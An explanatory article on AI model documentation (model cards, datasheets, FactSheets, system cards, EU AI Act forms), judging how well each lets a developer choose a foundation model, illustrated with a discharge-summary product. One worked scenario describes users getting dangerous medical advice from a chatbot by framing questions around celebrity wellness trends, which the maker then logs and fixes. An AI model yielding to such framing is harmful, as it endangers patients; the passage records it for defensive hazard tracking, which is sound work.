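# Model cards, datasheets and system cards: what developers need to know to choose a foundation model

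## What model documentation is and the choice it should inform

Model documentation is the material that the maker of a machine-learning model publishes about what the model is for, what data went into it, how it scored on tests and where it fails. The usual forms are the model card, the datasheet and the system card. Regulators and researchers read these documents, as do companies deciding which model to build a product on, and some makers write with those companies in mind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) names developers as its intended readers. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company said it hoped that fuller details on training data and intended uses would help people build better applications.

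### Foundation models and the companies that build on them

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others adapt it or build it into many different products. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The center chose the word "foundation" because such a model is central but incomplete. It also warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model it is based on. If a model tends to misread a drug abbreviation, a hospital app and a pharmacy chatbot built on it may both make the same mistake.

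*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores model makers on openness, traces a supply chain from data, hardware, energy, labour and code, through the model and a distribution channel, to the finished application. The channel is often an API, through which a customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) sorts the parties into data providers, model providers, intermediaries (such as firms that label data or monitor a running model) and user-facing providers, whose products the public uses. Model providers that bundle their own tools with a model can lock customers in, which makes a wrong choice hard to undo.

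A downstream developer is a person or company that builds a product on a model made by someone else; EU law uses the term "downstream provider". Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use "downstream developer" more narrowly, for those who modify the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). The wider sense fits here because a company that uses a model unmodified also has to choose one. Williams and colleagues also write that the maker is unlikely to know each industry well enough to adapt a model to it or to foresee every modification, while the downstream developer may lack access to the model or information about it.

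That developer could learn a great deal from the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but they don't come with a list of the training data. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, compares two Meta releases. For LLaMA, Meta broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a filtered web collection called CCNet. For Llama 2, it said only that it used a new mix of publicly available data.

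Hosted models can be just as opaque. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's training text was more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the languages as "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". A developer working in Spanish can infer that the training text included plenty of Spanish, but not how much or whether any of it was clinical. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google zero on a related item, whether it discloses the main sources of training data that come from people using its products.

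The lack of access also has consequences after launch. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a downstream developer who must explain each prediction its product makes. If the model were its own, the developer could vary the input and watch the output change, but with someone else's model it has to build its explanation on those its suppliers provide. That explanation can become less reliable as the supply chain lengthens.

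### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

A model card is a document that gives one trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one to two pages that would help prospective users compare models. They argued that existing documentation gave users very little help in judging whether a system suited their context. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Each does a single task, so a user knows which test result to look up. A foundation model has no single task, and its card tends to be broader. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduces the model as Google's most advanced "for complex tasks", which excludes very few uses.

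A datasheet is a document that describes one dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where even a capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They argued for documenting datasets because a model is unlikely to perform well in conditions that do not match its training or test data, which is directly relevant to choosing a model. They also acknowledged the form's limits and did not offer a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. OpenAI's training summary covers some of the same topics in far less detail.

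A system card describes a whole AI system, including the model and the components around it. Meta, quoted by NTIA, argued for the format on the grounds that the same image classifier may be used in a system that flags harmful posts or in one that recommends posts, so a card about the classifier alone leaves out much of what matters. The same is true of a downstream developer's product, which adds instructions, filters and perhaps a human check to the model. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts judged cardiology summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rewritten for patients. The experts agreed that the result was complete in 78% of 60 ratings when the model received the whole text at once, compared with 92% when it worked segment by segment. With only 20 source documents, the gap may be partly due to chance, but the model was the same both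 times, and a developer could not have learned which figure to expect from a document about GPT-4o alone.

Laboratories now use these names loosely. Anthropic's developer documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4.6 listed documents titled "System Card" under the heading "Model cards". Google DeepMind calls all its release documents model cards, from those for the flagship Gemini models to those for robot controllers, as its *Model cards* index shows. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier among many system cards. A developer therefore has to disregard a document's title and look at what it contains.

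The documentation may also leave out what a developer needs to know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main points, all about safety and security, such as the model's hacking ability, its resistance to manipulation and how well OpenAI can monitor it. These matter to a buyer, but they do not show whether the model can do a given job. The documents also change. On 22 September, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related test conversations, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. A health company that had copied the scores in the first week would have had the wrong numbers.

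### A requirement, and an example to carry it

A requirement is a testable statement of what a product must do, for whom and on what inputs, and what error is acceptable. "Good at medicine" is not a requirement because it specifies none of these. Fitness for use is how well a model meets the requirements of one stated use, so the same model can be fit for one product and unfit for another.

Suppose a company wants a model to turn hospital discharge notes into plain summaries for patients, in English and Spanish, without omitting any medication change. US rules require hospitals to let patients see their notes online, and *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* reports that these notes contain abbreviations, hard-to-follow sentences and jargon. The American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade reading level for such notes, and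 the National Institutes of Health recommends a seventh- to eighth-grade level. The company's needs can be stated as four requirements.

| What the product must do | For whom and on what inputs | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| State every medicine started, stopped or changed in dose | Any discharge note that records such a change | No change omitted |
| Use plain language, at eighth-grade level or below | Patients with no medical training | The company revises any summary above that level |
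| Meet both standards in Spanish | Patients who read Spanish, from notes written in English | As for English, with Spanish results counted separately |
| Work on notes as clinicians actually write them | Notes with abbreviations and template text, from every department the product serves | No department exempt |

Plain language is probably the easiest of the four. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, a study of 50 summaries, AI lowered the typical reading level from eleventh grade to sixth or seventh grade.

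Medication is harder. Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral NeMo twice to write discharge instructions, once with a 21-word prompt and once with a 587-word prompt. In one case, the physician had lowered the dose of one blood-pressure drug, stopped a second, replaced a third, atenolol, with metoprolol, and prescribed two blood thinners. Both outputs fail the company's standard. The short-prompt version left out medication entirely. The long-prompt version mentioned metoprolol and the blood thinners but left out the explicit instruction to stop atenolol, so the patient could have taken both atenolol and metoprolol, which are similar drugs.

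The requirement must also specify the model's input. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) deals with a related task, writing the discharge summary itself from earlier hospital notes. Physicians make some decisions, including medication changes, only at discharge, so the earlier notes may omit them. A model working from those notes cannot report a change that they do not contain. The company in the example avoids this problem only if it gives the model the finished discharge note and the clinician recorded the change there.

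### Why matching a document to a requirement is an inference

A published document describes how a model performed on some test inputs. A developer choosing a model needs to know how it will perform on other inputs, which nobody has tested yet. The developer has to infer this from the published results, and the inference can be wrong for several reasons.

Most documented test results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The rule may measure something other than the requirement. Alqahtani and colleagues scored their outputs with BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, here the physician's own instructions. The long-prompt version scored 87% and the short-prompt version 79%, a gap that looks modest. Two physicians then rated 40 outputs from each version for safety. They judged 34 of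 the short-prompt outputs and 2 of the long-prompt outputs unsafe. They rated only 16 of the long-prompt outputs safe without changes. Alqahtani and colleagues take the 87% as a sign of clinical reliability, which is hard to reconcile with 24 of those 40 outputs being unsafe or needing changes. A developer could not have worked out from the score alone how high it must be for an output to be safe.

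A comparison with a reference text can also make a supported addition look like an invention. The long-prompt version told one patient about Valium, which the physician's instructions did not mention, and the researchers counted this as an invention. They may well have been right, but a comparison with the physician's text alone cannot show whether the patient's record supports an addition, a distinction that *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* makes. The company would want to forbid unsupported additions as firmly as omissions, and to check for them against the note.

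An average test result can hide how well a model works for the people a product is for. A disaggregated evaluation reports results for each subpopulation, meaning a part of the people or cases a model will meet, as well as the average. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) had professional translators grade 148 sections of real instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle, without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. In Spanish, 7% of machine-translated sections contained an error serious enough to affect care, the same share as for human translators. The machine's share was 41% in Vietnamese, 52% in Chinese and 92% in Somali. Pooled across the four languages, its share was about 48%, which would have discouraged the company from using a tool that matched professional translators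 in Spanish, the only language it needs.

The error rate per document also matters, because patients take home complete documents. Those Spanish errors fell in 8 of the 34 complete documents, or 24%. The tool was a dedicated translation model, which differs from a general language model, so the percentages do not apply to the company's candidates. The gap between languages is still a good reason to insist on separate Spanish results.

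A model can also score well from memory if its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called train-test overlap. The web crawl behind GPT-6 Astra ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, so it could have collected any benchmark posted openly in those years. OpenAI's training summary lists filters for quality, duplicates and unsafe material but mentions no step for removing test questions. Discharge notes that have never left a hospital's own systems are much less likely to be in the training data.

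A sound test may deliberately use unrepresentative cases. OpenAI built some of its safety tests for GPT-6 Astra from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. Such disclosure is uncommon if Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are right, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether its conclusions generalise. Test results also become outdated as models improve. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* cites potentially harmful inaccuracies in up to 18% of the discharge materials that earlier language models produced, and reports that newer models have reduced the risk. Published error rates for GPT-4o or Mistral NeMo are therefore a poor guide to how often a late-2026 model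 will fail, but they still help developers decide which failures to test for.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far a developer can trust this inference, all of them limited. Templates and laws set out what a model's maker should disclose, but they don't show whether anyone complies. Audits count the items that makers fill in, though a completed item may be vague or wrong. Interviews can reveal why writers leave things out and what readers look for, but only among the people who agreed to talk. Studies of adoption link details in model cards to downloads and recommendations, but a model may be popular because its maker is famous. Statistical tests of benchmarks measure how closely scores on one task track scores on another across many models. A developer can use them to estimate how a particular product is likely to perform, but not to be sure. Controlled tests on subpopulations and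 specialised terms come closest to the developer's question, but their results may not hold for models, groups or vocabulary that the researchers didn't test.

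## What model cards, datasheets and system cards ask for, field by field

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at technology companies and universities proposed five documentation templates that makers still use or borrow from. Four of them are lists of fields for the writer to fill in. The fifth, Meta's system card, has a layout but no fixed list. Each template describes a dataset, a trained model, a service that customers call over the internet, or a whole product. A developer who knows the fields can tell whether a missing fact is one the maker skipped or one the template doesn't include.

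### From one dataset to a whole system

A dataset's creators write its datasheet, mainly for people deciding whether to use the dataset. Gebru and colleagues circulated a first draft of the template in March 2018. Its questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under composition, the creators state whether the data is a representative sample of something larger and which subpopulations it identifies. Under preprocessing, they state what they did to the raw data, because those changes can make it unsuitable for some uses. For example, text reduced to a list of the words it contains can't be used for a task that depends on word order.

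Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions after trying them with product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers moved them into the sections on each stage of the work. They also created a separate section for suitable and unsuitable uses, which an early version reproduced in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) had covered under the reasons for creating the dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends admitting no training dataset to a registry without a datasheet.

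A Data Card is a more compact, structured summary of a dataset. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (*Data Cards*, 2022) developed the format at Google with 12 teams, which produced 22 cards. The format covers 31 themes, from funding to known skews in the data. The team that owns the dataset writes the card for people who will use the dataset or decide how others may use it, including reviewers who are not specialists. The card is not meant for the public that uses the finished product.

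The Data Card template covers each topic at three levels of detail. For sensitive human attributes, the writer first ticks the ones the dataset contains, from a list that includes age and language. The writer then states whether the team collected each attribute on purpose, and finally explains why the dataset includes it and how that might affect the dataset's use. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the ticks were the easiest part to supply but of little use. The explanations were the hardest part to write, and they helped readers assess risk.

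The organisation that builds a model writes its model card. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) intends the card for many readers, including software developers who build on the model's output, policymakers, and people affected by the model's decisions. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Some fields could settle a choice at once. For example, the field for out-of-scope uses might contain "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The template is most lenient on training data. Ideally, this section has as much detail as the one on evaluation data, but if the training data is proprietary, the template asks only for basic facts about how groups are distributed in it.

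*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, describes a document that covers a whole service. A service may combine several models, as when one turns speech into text and another translates the text. Arnold and colleagues pointed out that safe components can make an unsafe system. The supplier writes the FactSheet for developers who will send data to the service and use its output. These developers never handle the models or datasets directly and often know less about machine learning than the supplier's staff. Arnold and colleagues based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its own product meets a standard. The FactSheet's items cover purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage, which means the history of the data and models.

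A sample FactSheet for an imaginary fingerprint-checking service shows why a buyer should read the whole form. In its answer on fairness, the supplier reports that it tested for differences between groups and observed none, but its subjects were its own employees and other office workers in the building. Under another heading, the supplier admits that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour. The form is also lenient, since it accepts "N/A" and "Proprietary" as answers. The imaginary supplier answers only "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors performance over time.

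Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed the system card in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) for products in which several models feed one another. Their example is a content-ranking system that processes text, images and video before it computes a final ranking. They argued that lists of questions and answers may not explain such a chain, so a system card opens with a page that gives the system's purpose, authors and version, and a diagram of its parts. A reader can then open the model card for each model or follow an example input through the system step by step. The card is for specialists and for ordinary users who want to know what lies behind their experience. Meta later published 22 system cards for recommender systems on Facebook and Instagram.

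### What the fields cover

The table compares the fields, which makers often leave empty, with what a downstream developer needs to know.

| What a developer needs | Datasheet | Data Card | Model card | FactSheet | Meta's system card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Past, possible and unsuitable tasks | Known suitable and unsuitable uses | Intended uses and users; out-of-scope uses | Intended use of the output; unsuitable applications | The system's purpose |
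| Results by group | No results; subpopulations in the data and their shares | Distribution of human attributes; fairness evaluations | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Bias checks, with error rates by group | In the linked model cards |
| Languages and domains in the training data | What the data represents, and how representative it is | Subject domains; language as a human attribute | At minimum, how groups are distributed in the data | Training datasets, with their datasheets if available | In the linked model cards |
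| Evaluation conditions | Recommended split into training and test data | Past uses of the dataset and the performance achieved | Test data and the reason for choosing it; metrics, thresholds, uncertainty | Test data, method and metrics; any third-party tests | Summary of overall performance; an example input |
| Version | Updates, corrections, support for older versions | Current version; last and next update | Version, date, changes from earlier versions | First and latest release; last model update | Current version |
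| Surrounding safeguards | Steps a user could take to reduce harm | Handling of sensitive data | Mitigations during development | Human oversight, tests against attack, barriers to unsuitable use | Diagram of components; information on human review |
| Cost and limits | Licence fees; errors and noise in the data | Risks, limitations and trade-offs | Caveats and recommendations | Speed, capacity and availability; expected performance on unfamiliar data | No set field |

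The company that wants plain summaries of discharge notes in English and Spanish would learn most about test conditions from a fully completed model card, and most about the behaviour of a hosted service from a FactSheet. Neither has a field for the price of using the model, but the company can easily find that in a supplier's price list. Language is a more serious gap. Only the Data Card template names it, and a Data Card describes one dataset, whereas a foundation model's training text may come from many. A maker could fill in every training-data field of a model card without stating how much of the text was Spanish.

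### Results by group and by combinations of groups

The model card's most demanding field is a breakdown of test results by group. Mitchell and colleagues called for it because the makers of face recognition and other systems tended to learn of systematic errors only after release, from the people affected. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. Gebru and colleagues cite a later study, by Buolamwini and Gebru, of three commercial systems that classify gender from photographs. The systems made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% on darker-skinned women.

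Other industries had already learned the same lesson. Crash tests began to include dummies modeled on typical women only after research on real side impacts showed that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries. Drug trials with only male participants led to doses that were too high for women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender.

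Mitchell and colleagues list groups of people, the instrument that captures the input (such as a camera) and the environment (such as poor light) as factors that can change a model's performance. For discharge notes, the counterparts of instrument and environment might be the hospital's record software and the department's habits of abbreviation. Separate prompts on the card cover the factors the maker expects to matter and those it tested, and the maker has to explain any difference, so a buyer can see which tests are missing. In the sample card for a smile detector, the expected factors include age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens and lighting. The maker tested only age and gender, because the public dataset it used had no labels for the rest.

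Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, such as older women, and took the reasoning from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Crenshaw described a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges concluded that the company could not have done so because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so counting by sex and race separately hid that the company had no jobs for Black women.

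The same thing can happen with error rates. Suppose the company tests 400 discharge summaries, 100 for each combination of language and department, and counts those that omit a medication change:

| | Cardiology | Surgery | Both departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Spanish | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Both languages | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A Spanish-speaking heart patient is five times as likely as an English-speaking one to receive a summary with an omission. The model still looks equally good in English and Spanish when results are split only by language, and in cardiology and surgery when they are split only by department.

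The kind of error matters too. The smile detector's reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for anyone else. For men overall, the more notable problem was missed smiles. Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting all the error types and explaining which ones the maker prioritized, since people affected by a system may weigh them differently from its operator. In surveillance, the operator wants few misses, while the people being watched want few false alarms. For the discharge summaries, a miss would be an omitted medication change and a false alarm would be an invented one, and a single accuracy score would combine the two.

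Such breakdowns need a lot of test data. With 10 errors in 100 summaries, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, which is why Mitchell and colleagues stressed confidence intervals for small groups. Combining two languages, three age bands and ten departments gives 60 groups, which would need 6,000 summaries at 100 each. Testers also need to know who belongs to which group, and that information may be private or disputed. For race and gender, Mitchell and colleagues preferred labels people had chosen for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as an observer's perception.

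Artificial test data can fill some of the gaps. For the second sample card, which covers a detector of toxic comments, the testers inserted words for different identities into template sentences. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while version 5 performed more evenly across the terms. The card notes that such sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. Buyers also need to watch for changes between versions, since a card for version 1 would have misled anyone using version 5.

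### When the model has no single task

A model card needs a specific intended use because the choices about evaluation depend on it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the choice of groups depends on the model's intended use and deployment context. The choice of metrics also depends on the intended use, and the test data should represent both typical uses and difficult cases.

The maker of the smile detector can work out the relevant groups by asking what varies between photographs of faces. A foundation model might summarise discharge notes for one customer, compare contracts for another and write software for a third. The relevant groups include Spanish readers and surgical patients for the notes, and might be legal systems for the contracts and programming languages for the software. No maker can list every such group, let alone test every combination. Mitchell and colleagues also allowed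 makers to state intended uses as broadly as they wished, so an entry such as Google DeepMind's "for complex tasks" is valid.

Gebru and colleagues wrote that creators cannot anticipate every use or misuse of a dataset, and Pushkarna and colleagues asked only for the uses a team already knew to be suitable or unsuitable. These limits are realistic, but they make omissions hard to interpret. If a card does not mention medical summaries, the maker may have tested them and found nothing worth reporting, or may never have considered them. Participants in the Data Cards research said that known unknowns mattered as much to their decisions as known facts, and they wanted to know whether a maker was withholding information or did not have it. A foundation model's card would be more useful if it listed the important things the maker had not tested.

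Once a model is built into a specific product, its use has boundaries again. The discharge-summary company knows who its patients are, which departments send notes and which errors are dangerous, so it can fill in a model card's fields for its own product as the model's maker cannot. It needs the maker to describe each test precisely, including the inputs, languages, instructions and scoring, so that it can judge how closely any of the tests resembles its own use.

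### CLeAR and Blueprints of Trust

*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) proposes principles instead of another template. Documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Comparable documents share a format and content, so readers can compare models. Legible documents are clear to their intended readers, actionable ones give those readers enough detail to make a decision, and robust ones are kept up to date. The paper's 13 contributors include people who had worked on datasheets, model cards, FactSheets and system cards.

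These aims conflict, as Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge. A common format leaves less room for details that matter in only one case. Meta's system cards are easy to read but omit technical details about how the models work, while a complete datasheet may be too long and technical for a lay reader. One remedy is to publish separate versions for different readers, or a summary with the detail beneath it. The framework leaves open how to balance comparability against usefulness. A developer can use the principles to explain what is wrong with a document, but the principles include no threshold for adequacy.

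Robustness is difficult even for a diligent maker. For example, OpenAI's correction to GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores helped only developers who looked at the card again. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat propose a system card that software can read and that changes with every release. They complain that most system cards are PDFs or web pages whose sections and metrics differ between companies, and that most omit the parts around the model, such as filters, databases and access controls.

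The Hazard-Aware System Card has three essential parts. A blueprint sets out the system's components, the exact model versions, the origins of the data and the intended scope. A hazard analysis lists possible harms, how likely each is, and the safeguards against it. The third part lists the security and safety problems the maker has fixed in the current version. Each hazard has an identifier, as flaws in ordinary software do.

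The software that builds each release would also produce the card. It would collect model versions, test results, filter settings and hazard records from the company's existing tools and put them into a file with a fixed structure. It would then check the file against that structure, sign it, label it with the release number and make a copy for people to read. A customer's software could read the file and, for example, block a new release if a known hazard had no recorded fix or if the safeguards had reverted to an older version.

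In a worked scenario, users of an imaginary health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The maker records the problem as hazard ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes version 1.3 of the card. A customer could see in the card's history what had gone wrong and what had changed. The entry for version 1.2 is less helpful. It records a change to the model's parameters that made the chatbot faster and includes a note that no safety components were affected, but it omits whether the answers became less accurate. If the discharge-summary company received such an entry, it would have to run its own tests again.

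Another weakness of the proposal is that no central body issues the hazard identifiers, so each company would assign its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that this could cause overlaps and confusion. They also expect makers to object that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. To limit the help to attackers, they suggest publishing the general hazard and sharing the exact method of exploiting it only with trusted parties. They accept that a carefully assembled dataset may deserve protection from competitors, but think that companies treat far too much as secret. The share of Spanish in the training text would be a good first disclosure, since it would reveal little about how the maker assembled its data.

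This proposal differs from the original datasheet on automation. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to produce datasheets, because answering the questions was supposed to make creators think about their choices while they could still change them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply in effect that busy engineers will not keep a handwritten card up to date. Both can be right about different fields. Pushkarna and colleagues found that software could often supply sizes, statistics and other technical facts more accurately than people, but could rarely explain why a team had made a decision. That suggests using software to fill in version numbers and test scores, and having a person explain why a use is excluded.

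### One standard form or a form for each domain

A single form would help developers choose between models. If one maker reports omissions and another reports similarity to a reference text, developers cannot compare their results. Arnold and colleagues add that a supplier free to choose its metrics and test conditions may pick the ones that make its service look better, so they wanted standards to fix both. They compare the result to nutrition labels, which let buyers without expert knowledge compare foods. A common form also makes the automatic checks in *Blueprints of Trust* possible across suppliers.

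Arnold and colleagues doubted that anyone could write one complete set of items, because what a buyer needs to know often depends on the industry and context. Chmielinski and colleagues compare cancer detection with spam filtering. Software that looks for cancer in medical images should report above all how many cancers it misses. For a spam filter, overall accuracy may be the better measure, because losing a legitimate message can be as bad as letting spam through. A form that required only accuracy would suit the spam filter but could hide how many cancers the other software misses.

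Teams that start with the same form may not keep to it. At Google, Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams delete sections that did not apply and reword questions to suit their datasets, until the cards no longer matched. Other teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset and carried over answers that were wrong for their own, so the cards were easy to compare but the comparison was useless.

Chmielinski and colleagues favour a shared base with additions for each domain, which seems the most workable answer. The additions need not be long. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) found that datasheets already covered some security-relevant information, so only a few questions were missing. For discharge summaries, the base would include the model version, intended uses and test conditions. The medical addition would include separate counts of omitted and invented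 medication changes for each language and type of note. The model's maker is well placed to fill in the base, but the medical questions have to come from people who know what a discharge note is for and which mistakes in it can hurt a patient. Legislators and regulators have since drawn up their own forms, some specific to health software.

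## Disclosure rules in the European Union and in US health software

The templates that researchers proposed between 2018 and 2022 are voluntary, but the European Union and the US health department have since made specific disclosures mandatory. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a foundation model to give information about it to the companies that build on it. The US rule required companies that sell electronic health record software to hospitals and clinics to disclose information about the predictive tools in that software. It took effect in January 2025, but the department has repealed it, effective 28 December 2026, partly on the grounds that clinicians rarely read the disclosures.

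### What the AI Act requires of model makers

The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". Under Article 53(1)(b), the model's maker must give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into its own AI system. The documentation should enable that company to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own duties under the Act. The article also protects the maker's trade secrets.

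Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets out the minimum that a model's maker must document. The maker must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, and its acceptable use policy. The maker must also give the release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. Lastly, the maker must explain how to connect the model to other software and provide information on the training, testing and validation data, "including the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies".

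Most of these items help a developer tell whether it can connect the model to its product. The company that wants plain summaries of discharge notes could rule out a model whose maximum input is shorter than a long note. None of the items is a measure of how well the model performs. Under the article, developers should understand the model's limitations, but the annex has no item for them.

In July 2025 the EU issued a voluntary code of practice that makers can sign to show how they comply. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Signatories promise to document a fixed set of facts by the time they release a model, either on the code's Model Documentation Form or in another format. They also promise to update the documentation when the facts change and to keep old versions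 for ten years after release. They promise developers only the latest version, so a developer whose product suddenly behaves differently may be unable to compare it with the old one.

Some developers will get no form, because the code's documentation measures do not apply to makers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and meet the Act's conditions, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. A company that picks a small open-weight model may therefore have to rely on whatever card the maker chose to publish, though it can run the model on its own machines and test it freely. A company that fine-tunes a model can also become, in law, the maker of the modified version, but its duties then cover only what it changed.

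### The Model Documentation Form, row by row

The *Model Documentation Form*, in the copy hosted by the firm IBF Solutions, marks which information is for the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for these models), national authorities and downstream providers. Model makers should offer downstream developers their share without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks for it and states a legal basis and a purpose.

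| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy; intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of AI system the model can, or should not, go into | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of data (such as text or images) and where it came from, by category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
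| How the maker cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Instructions, hardware and software needed to integrate the model | No | No | Yes |
| Domain, geography and language of the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the maker obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
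| Steps taken against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process and the reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computation and energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

The row on intended uses goes to all three recipients, with a recommended length of 200 words, but it is less informative than its title suggests. The maker can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, so it need not name any intended task. The form's examples of intended uses include translation, data analysis, customer support and a "variety of natural language tasks", which would fit almost any language model. The row on kinds of AI system offers the same choice. If the maker forbids medical use in either row, the discharge-summary company can rule the model out, but otherwise it learns only that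 it may use the model.

The row on data origin has six checkboxes: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. The maker of a large model may well tick most of them, and the ticks are probably as uninformative as they were on Google's Data Cards. A maker could correctly tick "web crawling" whether its model was trained on millions of pages of Spanish medical text or on hardly any.

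The row on data processing is more promising because it gives the maker a recommended limit of 300 words to describe how it filtered and altered the data. A maker could use this space to explain how it removed benchmark questions, which would help a developer decide whether to trust the model's scores, but the form has no instruction to do so. Its examples of processing are removing advertisements, splitting text into tokens, and translating text into another language and back to create more of it.

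### Language, domain and test results

The row on the data's scope covers domain (with healthcare as the first example), geography and language, again in about 200 words. This row would help the discharge-summary company most, because it could show whether the data included much medical writing in Spanish. The form marks it for the AI Office and national authorities but not for downstream providers. Annex XII is worded broadly enough to cover it, since it requires "information on the data", including its type, provenance and curation. The form gives developers only those three.

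Protecting trade secrets is the most likely reason, but it is a weak one for this row, because a general description in 200 words would help a competitor very little. The Act also reduces the secrecy, since Article 53(1)(d) separately requires providers to publish a summary of the training content. The European Union's code states that some of the form's contents may have to appear in that summary in condensed form. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions languages, though only in the vague terms quoted earlier. A developer may therefore learn something about language from a public web page that it could not have learned from the form.

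The form has no row for benchmark results, for any recipient. The closest is a row for the "benchmarked" amount of computation that the model uses to produce an output, which goes only to the authorities. Article 53(1)(a), which covers the documentation that makers keep for regulators, does mention the results of a model's evaluation. Makers of models with systemic risk have further documentation duties, which are in the code's safety and security chapter, but neither these duties nor Article 53(1)(a) entitles a downstream developer to benchmark scores.

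The legal form doesn't require test scores, so a maker could complete every row accurately and the company would still not know whether the model drops medication changes, in English or in Spanish. The voluntary model card of 2019 covered far more about fitness for use. One reason to leave scores out is that a fixed list of benchmarks would soon contain tests on which every model did well. Another is that makers already publish their best scores voluntarily. But they can omit their poor results, and a form could require makers to disclose test conditions without naming any test.

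### How developers can ask for more

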